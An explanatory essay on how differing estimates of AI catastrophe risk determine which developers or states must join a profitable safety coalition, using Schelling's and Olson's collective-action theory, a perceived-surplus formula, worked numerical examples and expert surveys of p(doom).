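# How differing estimates of AI catastrophe change who must join a profitable safety coalition

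## What makes a safety coalition profitable, and where risk estimates enter

A safety coalition is a group of AI developers, or of governments with power over developers, whose members agree to slow or limit work on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), or to spend on its safety, beyond what each would do alone. Members give up money and market position to lower the chance of a catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of a powerful AI system. A coalition is profitable when every member, by its own estimate of the danger, gains at least as much from the lower risk as it gives up, after counting any payments it receives for joining. The minimum profitable coalition is the smallest group that meets this condition, and there may be more than one.

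Who belongs in that group depends partly on how likely each actor thinks a catastrophe is. The theory for working this out comes mostly from economic research in the 1960s and 1970s on why groups with a common interest often fail to act on it, and from later economic studies of environmental treaties. Formal models of AI competition are more recent and tend to have either two players or identical players.

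### Lower risk as a public good

Economists call a good public when one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can shut others out. A stable climate is a standard example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this definition to AI and find that it fits some parts of safety work better than others. A developer can patent a testing method or keep it secret, and computing power and skilled staff are scarce, like other private goods. Reduced risk fits the definition better, because if two leading developers slow down and make a catastrophe less likely, the risk also falls for their rivals and for countries that build no AI.

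In models of the AI race, the same idea appears as a harm that all developers share. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat loss of control as a "public cost" because it threatens both a developer and its rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two competing firms and a single disaster that would end both firms' profits. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows any number of players, and its equations subtract the same expected disaster loss from the winner's payoff and the followers' payoffs.

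Goods of this kind are prone to free riding, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains as taking a benefit without contributing to it. A developer that slows down bears the full burden but gets only its own share of the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues warn that firms and states may underinvest in safety for this reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem among governments, each of which gains when other nations restrict dangerous capabilities but would like to keep its own development advantages.

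A second reason to hold back is the fear that a rival will pull ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes developers who want to slow down, or claim to, but cannot because the others would overtake them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. When both firms race at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β. A firm that pauses while its rival races loses profit at rate β. If the two started level, pausing alone also doesn't reduce the danger, which depends on how far the more capable firm has run ahead of safety research, because that gap widens as fast with one firm racing as with two.

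None of this makes refusal to cooperate inevitable. How dangerous AI is helps determine which game the players are in. The AI race is often described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which assumes that advanced AI could pose risks from which nobody can be shielded, points out that in one formal model the race has this structure for only some parameter values. For others it is a coordination game, in which each side would restrain itself if it could count on the other to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that mutual racing is an equilibrium at low and intermediate levels of danger but not at high ones.

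### The smallest group that gains

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling works out how many people must restrain themselves before they benefit from doing so. Each of n people chooses whether to join a self-restraining coalition or carry on as before. Carrying on is better for each person whatever the others do, but everyone does better when more of the others join. There is then some number k, greater than one, such that if at least k people join, they do better than if nobody had joined, even though the rest carry on. If fewer than k join, they do not. If k equals n, the coalition benefits its members only if everybody joins.

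Schelling draws this as two curves plotted against the number of joiners. The payoff to joining starts below zero, because a lone joiner bears the burden and gains almost nothing, and rises past zero at k. The payoff to staying out starts at zero and is always higher than the payoff to joining. So a coalition of k members can profit, but outsiders profit more.

Even among identical developers, the size of the smallest profitable coalition, k, depends on how much danger they see. Suppose ten developers each put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and would each lose 100 units in one. Each developer that joins removes a tenth of the original danger but gives up 3.5 units. A coalition of m members therefore reduces the expected loss of each of the ten developers by m units, whether or not they join. Three members would each be 0.5 worse off than with no coalition, while four would each be 0.5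 better off, so k is four. The six developers outside gain 4 each. If all ten put the chance at 4% instead, k rises to nine.

The four members have little leverage over the other six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a subgroup cannot punish free riders by stopping its own effort without hurting itself.

In one of Schelling's examples, whalers who respect a quota gain nothing if enough other ships hunt without limit. In another, shipowners who build a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost, no matter how many others use it for free. Restraint by AI developers resembles the whaling case, because one unrestrained leader can undo what the rest achieve. Paying somebody else to hold back is closer to the lighthouse case, because it does not matter who pays as long as the money covers the cost.

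Sometimes one actor is enough. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, calls a group "privileged" when at least one member gains so much from the shared good that it has reason to provide it alone, even if it must bear the whole burden. This is the case k = 1, which Schelling's definition leaves out. In AI, it would take a developer that greatly feared catastrophe and was so far ahead that its own pause removed much of the risk. Roussel and colleagues find something close to this in one region of their two-state model, where the front-runner pauses out of fear of catastrophe. The laggard sees a small chance to overtake and keeps racing, so the front-runner's pause does not secure the safety that both would enjoy. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might fill the privileged role by setting and enforcing safety standards in their own interest, though they add that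 doing so without coordination could intensify the race.

Even a privileged group can fail for a while, Olson notes, because each member able to pay for the shared good might refuse in the mistaken belief that another will. More often no single member has enough at stake to pay alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who contributes. Olson calls such a group "intermediate" and says it may or may not obtain the good, but never without some coordination. A field with a few leading developers is closer to this than to a privileged group or to the anonymous mass of taxpayers and consumers whom Olson thought unlikely to organise at all.

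### Which members, and not only how many

Schelling's k specifies how many people a coalition needs, but not which ones, because everyone in the basic model has the same payoffs and the same influence on everyone else. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* makes a similar assumption about AI: all players have the same sunk cost and face the same disaster loss, so at the outset possible coalitions differ only in size. Late in the 1973 paper, Schelling relaxes the assumption and warns that the incentives of any subset will then "depend on just which people they are". In one of the diagrams that follow, about thirty percent of the population can form a worthwhile coalition, but only if they are the people with the lowest costs of joining. Another ten percent have such high costs that no coalition of any size would interest them.

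Unequal power matters as well as unequal cost. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models states of different sizes that contribute to a public good over many rounds. The largest state proposes who should contribute and how much, and each state's effort counts in proportion to its size. In the model, a very large leading state gathers a small coalition of heavy contributors, while a smaller leading state gathers a broader coalition whose members each do less. An agreement with many signatories can therefore involve shallow commitments.

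Olson expected a group whose members value a shared good very differently to be more likely to obtain it than a uniform group of the same size, because the member who values it most may gain enough to provide it alone. The others then benefit without contributing, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small" in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008).

The most important difference between potential members of a safety coalition is how much of the danger depends on each. A pact among a hundred governments without frontier developers could leave the risk almost unchanged. A member is indispensable if most of the risk remains without it, whatever the others do. Such a member also has bargaining power because, as Olson points out, anyone who can single-handedly deprive the rest of a large gain can hold out for bribes.

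### The perceived surplus

Whether an actor gains from a coalition depends on four quantities. The first is its risk estimate, p, which is the probability it assigns to an AI catastrophe within a stated period if no coalition forms. The second is its loss, L, which is how bad the catastrophe would be for that actor, in the same units as its costs. Without a coalition, the actor therefore expects to lose p × L.

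A coalition removes some fraction r of the risk, from 0 to 1, which is its effectiveness. The expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L. A member also gives up c, its cost of restraint, which includes lost competitive advantage. The difference between the two positions is the actor's perceived surplus before any payments:

perceived surplus = p × r × L − c

For example, if p is 10%, r is 0.5 and L is 100, the coalition is worth 5 to the actor, so the actor gains by joining if it gives up less than 5 through restraint.

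The surplus is "perceived" because p is the actor's own opinion. Two developers with the same costs and stakes can reach opposite conclusions about the same draft agreement without either miscalculating. The models of AI competition described above mostly leave out such disagreement. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms share a single function that links capability to danger. Roussel and colleagues fix the catastrophic risk from racing at 15% and vary how bad the players think loss of control would be. Varying L has much the same effect on the surplus as varying p, since the two enter only as a product. An actor with an estimate of 5% and a loss of 200 makes the same choice as one with 10% and 100. Giving every actor the same L puts all the disagreement into p, where it is easier to see.

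The value of r depends on who is in the coalition, and it does not necessarily rise evenly as members join. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety efforts in which contributions add up, efforts that are only as good as their weakest link, and breakthroughs that one party can make for everyone. Restraint among evenly matched leaders is much like the weakest-link case, because the danger won't fall by much unless they all hold back. The value of r is also unlikely to reach 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that are already ahead of safety research continue to create risk during a pause, until the research catches up.

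The formula treats the cost c as fixed, but in the same model the cost of pausing depends on whether the other firm also pauses. A firm that pauses alone gives up profit growth of α, while each firm gives up only α − β if both pause. A fixed c therefore makes acting alone look somewhat better than it is. The formula also assumes that actors care only about expected losses, with no special aversion to extreme outcomes, and that they agree about r. A sceptic may well accept the danger but doubt that a particular pact would reduce it, which would lower the surplus just as a lower p does.

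### Profitable, effective and stable

A coalition is profitable if every member has a positive surplus. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, define profitability by whether each member gains relative to its position when no country cooperates, and the perceived surplus measures the same gain. A profitable coalition may still achieve little. Members of a pact that requires only a token effort give up almost nothing, so the pact can be profitable while r is close to zero. Effectiveness has to be checked separately, and the profit calculation does not determine what standard to use (half the risk removed, say, or nine-tenths).

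A member deciding whether to stay in a coalition compares membership with leaving while the others carry on, not with a world without the coalition. Carraro and Siniscalco call a coalition stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A member that can leave and keep most of the benefit may do so even though the coalition is profitable for it. The tests for profitability and stability coincide if one departure would end the whole agreement, because leaving then means going back to no cooperation.

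### Four actors who agree about the risk

A hypothetical case with four actors combines these elements. Its figures are illustrative and do not describe any real company or state. A and B lead in frontier AI. C also develops AI but is too far behind for its restraint to matter within the period. D does not develop AI, and its restraint would mean spending on safety. Each of the four would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The value of r is 0.9 if A and B both restrain themselves, 0.1 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does.

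In the baseline all four put the risk at 10%. The last two columns give each actor's gain or loss compared with no coalition.

| Actor | Role | Loss (L) | Cost of restraint (c) | If it restrains itself alone | If only A and B restrain themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leader | 100 | 6 | 1 − 6 = −5 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| B | Leader | 100 | 8 | 1 − 8 = −7 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| C | Follower | 100 | 3 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 9 |
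| D | Non-developer | 100 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 9 |

A pact between the leaders is worth 10% × 0.9 × 100 = 9 to each of the four. A gives up 6 to join, for a net gain of 3, and B gives up 8, for a net gain of 1. Both gain by their own estimates, so neither needs a payment to join.

No actor gains by acting alone, so this is not a privileged group in Olson's sense. Payments could not change that, because restraint by A alone is worth 1 to each actor, or 4 in total, but costs A 6. Restraint by B alone is worth the same and costs B 8. Both leaders are indispensable, since r drops from 0.9 to 0.1 if either is missing.

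The smallest profitable coalition therefore has two members, and A and B are the only one of the six possible pairs that works. If C and D also joined, every member would still gain (6 for C and 8 for D), but r would stay at 0.9, so the 4 units that their restraint cost would buy no further safety. C and D matter only as possible payers. Each gains 9 from a pact to which it contributes nothing, far more than the leaders who bear the cost, and could pay up to 9 towards the pact without ending up worse off. In the baseline, the pact is profitable without their payments.

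B gains only a little, however. If all four put the risk at 5%, the same pact would still remove nine-tenths of the danger but would be worth only 4.5 to each of them, less than either leader's cost. Without payments, neither A nor B would have reason to sign it.

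## Establishing what each actor believes about the risk

The pact between the two leaders in the example works if both put the risk at 10% and fails if both put it at 5%. Published estimates of AI catastrophe differ by far more than that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual experts' estimates, from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of this gap is real disagreement, but people who give estimates also have different outcomes, periods and assumptions in mind. An estimate can serve as p only if its outcome, period and assumptions all match those of the coalition under study.

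### The event, the period and the condition

People in AI often call their estimate of the danger "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. As Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. These events need separate arguments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances, a case for extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Permanent loss of control might happen without any disaster, if people gradually hand over authority to systems they have come to depend on.

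Estimates of AI risk can vary more with the event being forecast than with the expert consulted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a 1% chance if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

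The loss, L, has to describe the same event as p. Multiplying the 62% by the loss from a tenth of humanity dying would overstate the expected loss at least twelvefold. The event should also be one that the coalition's restraint could prevent. A pact to slow frontier development would mainly affect loss of control and dangerous new capabilities, with much less effect on fraud committed with systems already on sale.

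The period matters for similar reasons. Assuming rapid progress, the same panel's median estimate rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100. Converting a figure from one period to another requires assuming how the danger is spread over time. If it were equal in every year, 10% over a century would amount to about 0.5% over five years, but people who fear future systems more than present ones don't think it is equal. Asking about the coalition's own period is safer, and the cost of restraint, c, should be measured over that same period.

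The formula uses the risk if no coalition forms, and that condition is what published estimates most often leave out. People who give an overall probability have usually made some allowance for how the world will react. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did so openly. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2025) reported that he considered the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but was optimistic because a higher risk would make humanity more likely to rally. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists reasoned similarly, expecting early warning events to bring protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

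Suppose leader B thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a pact with A, and that the pact would remove nine-tenths of it, leaving 1%. B also thinks the pact has an even chance of happening. If asked for the overall probability of catastrophe, B should say 5.5%, the average of 10% and 1%. An analyst who uses 5.5% as p will conclude that the pact is worth 4.95 to B, less than B's cost of 8. The correct figure is 10%, which makes the pact worth 9, so B gains 1 by joining. The analyst's figure was too low because it already included half of the pact's expected benefit.

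In general, if q is the probability that the actor gives to the coalition forming, then

overall estimate = p × (1 − q × r), so p = overall estimate / (1 − q × r)

The correction is small when an actor thinks a coalition is unlikely. If B gave the pact only a 10% chance, B's overall estimate would be 9.1%, close to the true p. The correction is largest for actors who expect an effective pact to succeed, so their optimism about cooperation can be mistaken for doubt about the danger.

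The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a roughly 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century needs this kind of correction. Ord explained that the figure already allowed for humanity coming to take the risks seriously, and that an estimate based on business as usual would have been substantially higher.

The formula compares the same world with and without the pact. Without it, developers can still add safeguards, and governments can still regulate at home. The actor should not simply imagine a future in which no coalition happens to form, because that might be a future without alarming incidents, and so safer than average. A good question for B would therefore be how likely people are to permanently lose control of an AI system within ten years if talks with A collapse over some unrelated dispute and everyone goes on deciding alone.

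### How far estimates spread

Few surveys have come close to that question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a talk at Harvard University. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) put differently worded questions to separate groups of AI researchers, totaling 2,778 people, in 2023. The table compares some of these surveys' results with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

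| Who answered | Event | Period and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No period or condition | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | No period or condition | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years, no condition | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
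| Experts on dangerous AI capabilities, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or harm to society on a similar scale | Five years, business as usual | Mean 21.5% |
| The same experts | The same outcome | Five years, with "pragmatic mitigations" | Mean 12% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk, March 2026 (before the talk) | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No period; AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded" | Median between 40% and 60% |
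| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is slow | Median 2% |
| The same panel | The same outcome | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid | Median 10% |

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much wording matters. The group asked about an outcome with one particular AI cause gave a higher median than the group asked about the same outcome from any AI cause, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. The same reversal appeared in a smaller 2022 survey. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median unchanged. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Only 15% of the people contacted for Grace and colleagues' own survey took part. Those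 who responded disagreed widely, and a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%, compared with a median of 5%.

Forecasting tournaments have compared specialists with "superforecasters", generalists with exceptional records of predicting other events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and rewarded them for persuading each other as well as for accuracy. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from this tournament of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Even without the seven participants who answered exactly zero, the individual answers behind this estimate ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

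The Forecasting Research Institute, which had also run the tournament, later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for months of structured discussion. The worried group, all specialists, estimated a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, estimated 0.12%. The discussions produced little convergence, so negotiators should not count on talks to produce a shared p.

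Experts are not more pessimistic than superforecasters about every outcome. For the smaller event in the 2026 survey (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050), the median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

Kestin and Soares added the words about unimpeded development to a question from the 2023 survey, which brought it closer to asking about the risk if no coalition forms. They say this may have raised the estimates, but it cannot explain the whole gap between their audience's median of about 50% and the survey's 5%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and a co-author. The hour-long event raised the median to the band between 60% and 80%. Of the people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% gave a higher estimate afterwards, while none of the ten self-described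 experts did.

The 2025 expert study is the most useful model for a coalition because Saeri and colleagues asked about two conditions. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments would continue as they were, without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% under the first condition to 12% under the second, which implies that such efforts would remove about 44% of the risk. For misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend), the estimate fell from 17% to 9%, which implies a reduction of nearly half.

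These fractions resemble r, but they don't measure the effect of any particular pact. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Business as usual is a somewhat more pessimistic assumption than "no coalition", since it excludes new precautions that developers might take alone. The participants rated only risks within their own expertise, about which they may have been unusually concerned.

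### What leaders and senior researchers have said

The views of the people who run the laboratories matter more than the median survey estimate, because a coalition is made up of particular actors rather than a sample of respondents. Their statements are mostly too vague to provide a value for p.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has estimated the risk several times. Fortune (2023) quoted his guess of "maybe 10% or 20%" for the risk that AI would "go wrong". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another remark, in which he put a 10–25% chance on something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

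Amodei gave the 25% in answer to a question about p(doom), a term he said he hated. *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025) explained the term as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but according to Windows Central, Axios's own post from the event gave the question as whether AI "ends in disaster". His answer did not specify extinction, a time period or a condition. He was clearer about the condition in his January 2026 essay. According to the summary in Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of damage to civilisation unless people intervene quickly and wisely, which is a warning about p rather than the final outcome.

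Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, also without giving a time period. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has called superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described the risk as "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Altman and Hassabis have both criticised the habit of asking for p(doom), and both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing is compatible with almost any p, since even a 1% chance of extinction might deserve that priority.

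Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, came closest to a complete estimate in September 2026, specifying both the event and the period. A colleague, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that AI "could kill all humans" and that, in Hubinger's personal view, the chance of this within the next decade was above 10%. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* adds that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low and feared a superintelligence that emerges as AI systems improve themselves. Hubinger did not say whether the figure allowed for an international agreement or a slowdown, and if it did, Hubinger's p is higher still.

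Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same week, was worried about a different event, an irreversible loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term. According to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026), he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better ways of aligning it, and thought that most people "could die" as a result. Estimating the chance of extinction would therefore require three more numbers: the chance that somebody builds such a system, the chance that control then fails, and the chance that this kills everyone.

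### Why informed people disagree

Experts' estimates differ partly because some know the arguments about AI risk better than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which many highly skilled researchers had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, participants who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates, perhaps because the arguments are persuasive or because people who are already worried spend more time on them.

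In *Why They Disagree*, first released in 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact steps at which opposing arguments diverge. They used several large language models to analyze what guests said about AI's effects in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show with many guests from AI. Two models worked on each passage separately, and a third reconciled their results. The models divided each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, then sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions, and values.

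The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and 7,526 of the pairs were contradictory. They then used models to look for the disagreements in each pair that would remain even if the speakers settled all their other differences, called root disagreements. Beliefs about cause and effect (40% of the roots) and forecasts (26%) were much more common among the roots than among the premises, while current facts (19%) and values (11%) were much less common.

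LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and about whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure once it had begun.

This suggests that most of the disagreement is about p and r and little is about L, which supports giving every actor the same loss, as the example does. The values of p and r are not independent. Somebody who thinks that developers can correct failures as they arise will have a low p. Somebody who thinks that permanent control is impossible may have a very high p but see little value in a pact that only delays the technology, because r would be low.

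The evidence is limited because podcast guests are not negotiators, and what they say in an interview may differ from their private reasons. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements. However, the researchers point out that the earlier face-to-face project between worried and sceptical forecasters also traced the dispute more to forecasts and causal beliefs than to morals.

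### Errors in using stated estimates

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that these numbers mean much, and portrays p(doom) as a made-up number that spares people from keeping a complicated question in their heads. The experiments on wording support this doubt. But an actor that accepts or refuses a costly pact acts as if the risk were above or below some level, whether or not it names a number. A range is often enough, because precision matters only where it would change the decision.

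A more avoidable error is to combine estimates of different events. Roussel and colleagues justify the 15% risk in their model by citing a median of about 5% for extinction, an older figure of 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes, and the finding that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster. The last figure is a share of researchers, not a probability of disaster. The 15% may be a reasonable assumption for a model, but no group of experts gave it as an answer to one question. Press reports can also describe the event imprecisely. Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), described the 21.5% from the 2025 expert study as a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or of mass harm that could kill millions. Financial losses of $100 billion without any deaths would also have met the study's threshold.

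It is just as easy to mistake one person's view for their organisation's. When Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, supported Coxon's warning, he wrote that he was speaking for himself and not for the company, as Fortune (2026) reported. Marks also said that more senior employees tend to be more worried, so p differs even within one firm.

How a group combines its members' views can decide whether it joins a pact. Suppose leader A has a five-person board whose members put the risk at 2%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 20%. At their average of 8.8%, the pact with B is worth 7.92, more than A's cost of 6. But if the board decides by majority vote, it turns the pact down, because the middle member's estimate is only 5%. In a government, the relevant p is the estimate of whoever can commit the state, which may differ greatly from the estimates of its scientists or its public.

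Actors may also have reasons to misstate their views. Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful or to win rules that favour them. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, and Axios reported that many people took it for either a blunder or "fear marketing". A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei angrily denied that warnings about AI were part of a plan to control the industry. Coxon describes the opposite bias in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), saying that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but admit to fear in private. A coalition that offers payments gives actors another reason to sound unconcerned, since doubtful members can ask for more.

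### What conduct reveals

If what actors say is unreliable, one could try to infer p from what they do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) observes that leaders who mention risks of about 10–25% still continue to develop AI at full speed. One possible explanation is that they don't believe their own numbers.

In the four-actor example, restraint by one leader removes only a tenth of the risk, so pausing alone would benefit A only if A put the risk at 60% or more, and B only if B put it at 80% or more. Racing while the other leader races is therefore consistent with almost any estimate of the risk that the head of a laboratory has stated. In one region of Roussel and colleagues' model, two states race even though both acknowledge that the race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage even more.

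Refusing a joint pact is better evidence of what a leader believes than racing alone, but it still doesn't distinguish a low risk estimate (p) from a high cost (c). At a risk estimate of 5%, leader A would lose 1.5 by joining the pact with B. A leader with an estimate of 10% and a cost of 10.5 would lose the same amount. Both would refuse, and their refusals wouldn't show which of them was more worried. A third leader might also estimate the risk at 10%, with a cost of only 6, but refuse because it expects the other side to cheat and puts r at 0.5.

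Without payments, an actor gains from a pact when r is greater than c / (p × L), so an observer can infer at most that ratio, even from a long record of pacts accepted and refused. If the actor did not bargain strategically, its reactions to offers of money could let the observer estimate c and p × L separately, in money terms, but not separate p from L.

Stated estimates and conduct are therefore most useful as checks on each other. Suppose a leader says that its p is 10%, agrees that a pact would remove nine-tenths of the risk, and still refuses to join. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, joining must cost the leader more than 9. Outsiders can compare that figure with the revenue and market position that restraint would put at risk. If the cost looks closer to 6, the leader has probably overstated its fear of catastrophe or its confidence in the pact, or the loss matters less to it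 than 100.

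## Finding the estimate at which each actor would accept restraint

A leader that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% might gain from one pact and lose from another. By its own estimate, it gains when its perceived surplus (p × r × L − c) is above zero. Setting the surplus to zero and solving for p gives the break-even estimate, the lowest risk estimate at which an actor gains from a pact without receiving a payment:

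break-even estimate = c / (r × L)

In the four-actor example, each actor would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and a pact that includes both leaders removes nine-tenths of the risk, so r × L is 90. If one leader restrains itself alone, r × L is only 10.

| Actor | Cost of restraint (c) | Break-even estimate if A and B both restrain themselves | Break-even estimate if it acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6.7% | 60% |
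| B | 8 | 8.9% | 80% |
| C | 3 | 3.3% | None |
| D | 1 | 1.1% | None |

C and D have no break-even estimate for acting alone, because their restraint does not reduce the risk. Their figures of 3.3% and 1.1% come from comparing joining the leaders' pact with having no pact, although they would do even better by staying outside the leaders' pact.

An actor is a sceptic about a pact if its risk estimate is below its break-even estimate for that pact. Break-even estimates differ between actors, so even the most worried actor can be a sceptic. Suppose A puts the risk at 7%, B at 8.5% and D at 2%. If B's break-even estimate is above 8.5%, while A's is below 7% and D's is below 2%, B is the only one that would lose by joining.

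An actor's break-even estimate rises in proportion to what it gives up by accepting restraint and falls as the pact becomes more effective. If A expected some cheating and estimated r at 0.45 instead of 0.9, its break-even estimate would double to 13.3%. If A estimated r below 0.06, it would refuse even if it were certain of catastrophe, because the pact would save it less than the 6 it had to give up.

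All these figures compare a pact with no pact, but a leader that already knows what the other leader will do faces a different choice. If B is going to restrain itself, restraint by A raises r from 0.1 to 0.9, which is worthwhile for A if it puts the risk at 7.5% or more (6 / 80). If B is going to race, restraint is worthwhile for A only if it puts the risk at 60% or more. For B, the corresponding figures are 10% and 80%. A leader whose estimate lies between its two figures does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this coordination game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

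### Two players and one prize

The example takes the cost of restraint as given, but models of the AI race usually derive it from the chance of winning that an actor gives up by holding back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher who writes as Ikaxas, contains one of the simplest of these models. The post responds to Hunter Ash, an online commentator who had argued that AI offers no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the view Ash was criticising, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone whose p(doom) is "well north of 50%".

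In Ikaxas's model, two players each choose whether to build superintelligence or to pause. If neither builds, both get 0. A player that builds first and keeps control of its system gains W, and its rival loses the same amount. With probability p, the winner loses control, and both players lose D. (This D is the loss called L in the surplus formula, not the actor D.) If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out. One player's expected payoffs are:

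| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player pauses | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pD |
| Player builds | (1 − p)W − pD | −pD |

If the rival pauses, the player should pause too when pD is greater than (1 − p)W. In other words, the expected loss from building must exceed the expected prize. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > W / (W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's 50% is correct only if D and W are equal. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a player whose rival pauses cannot lose.

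But if the rival builds, the player does better by building too, for any p below 100%. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below the threshold and a stag hunt when it is above. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, had earlier made a similar point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor.

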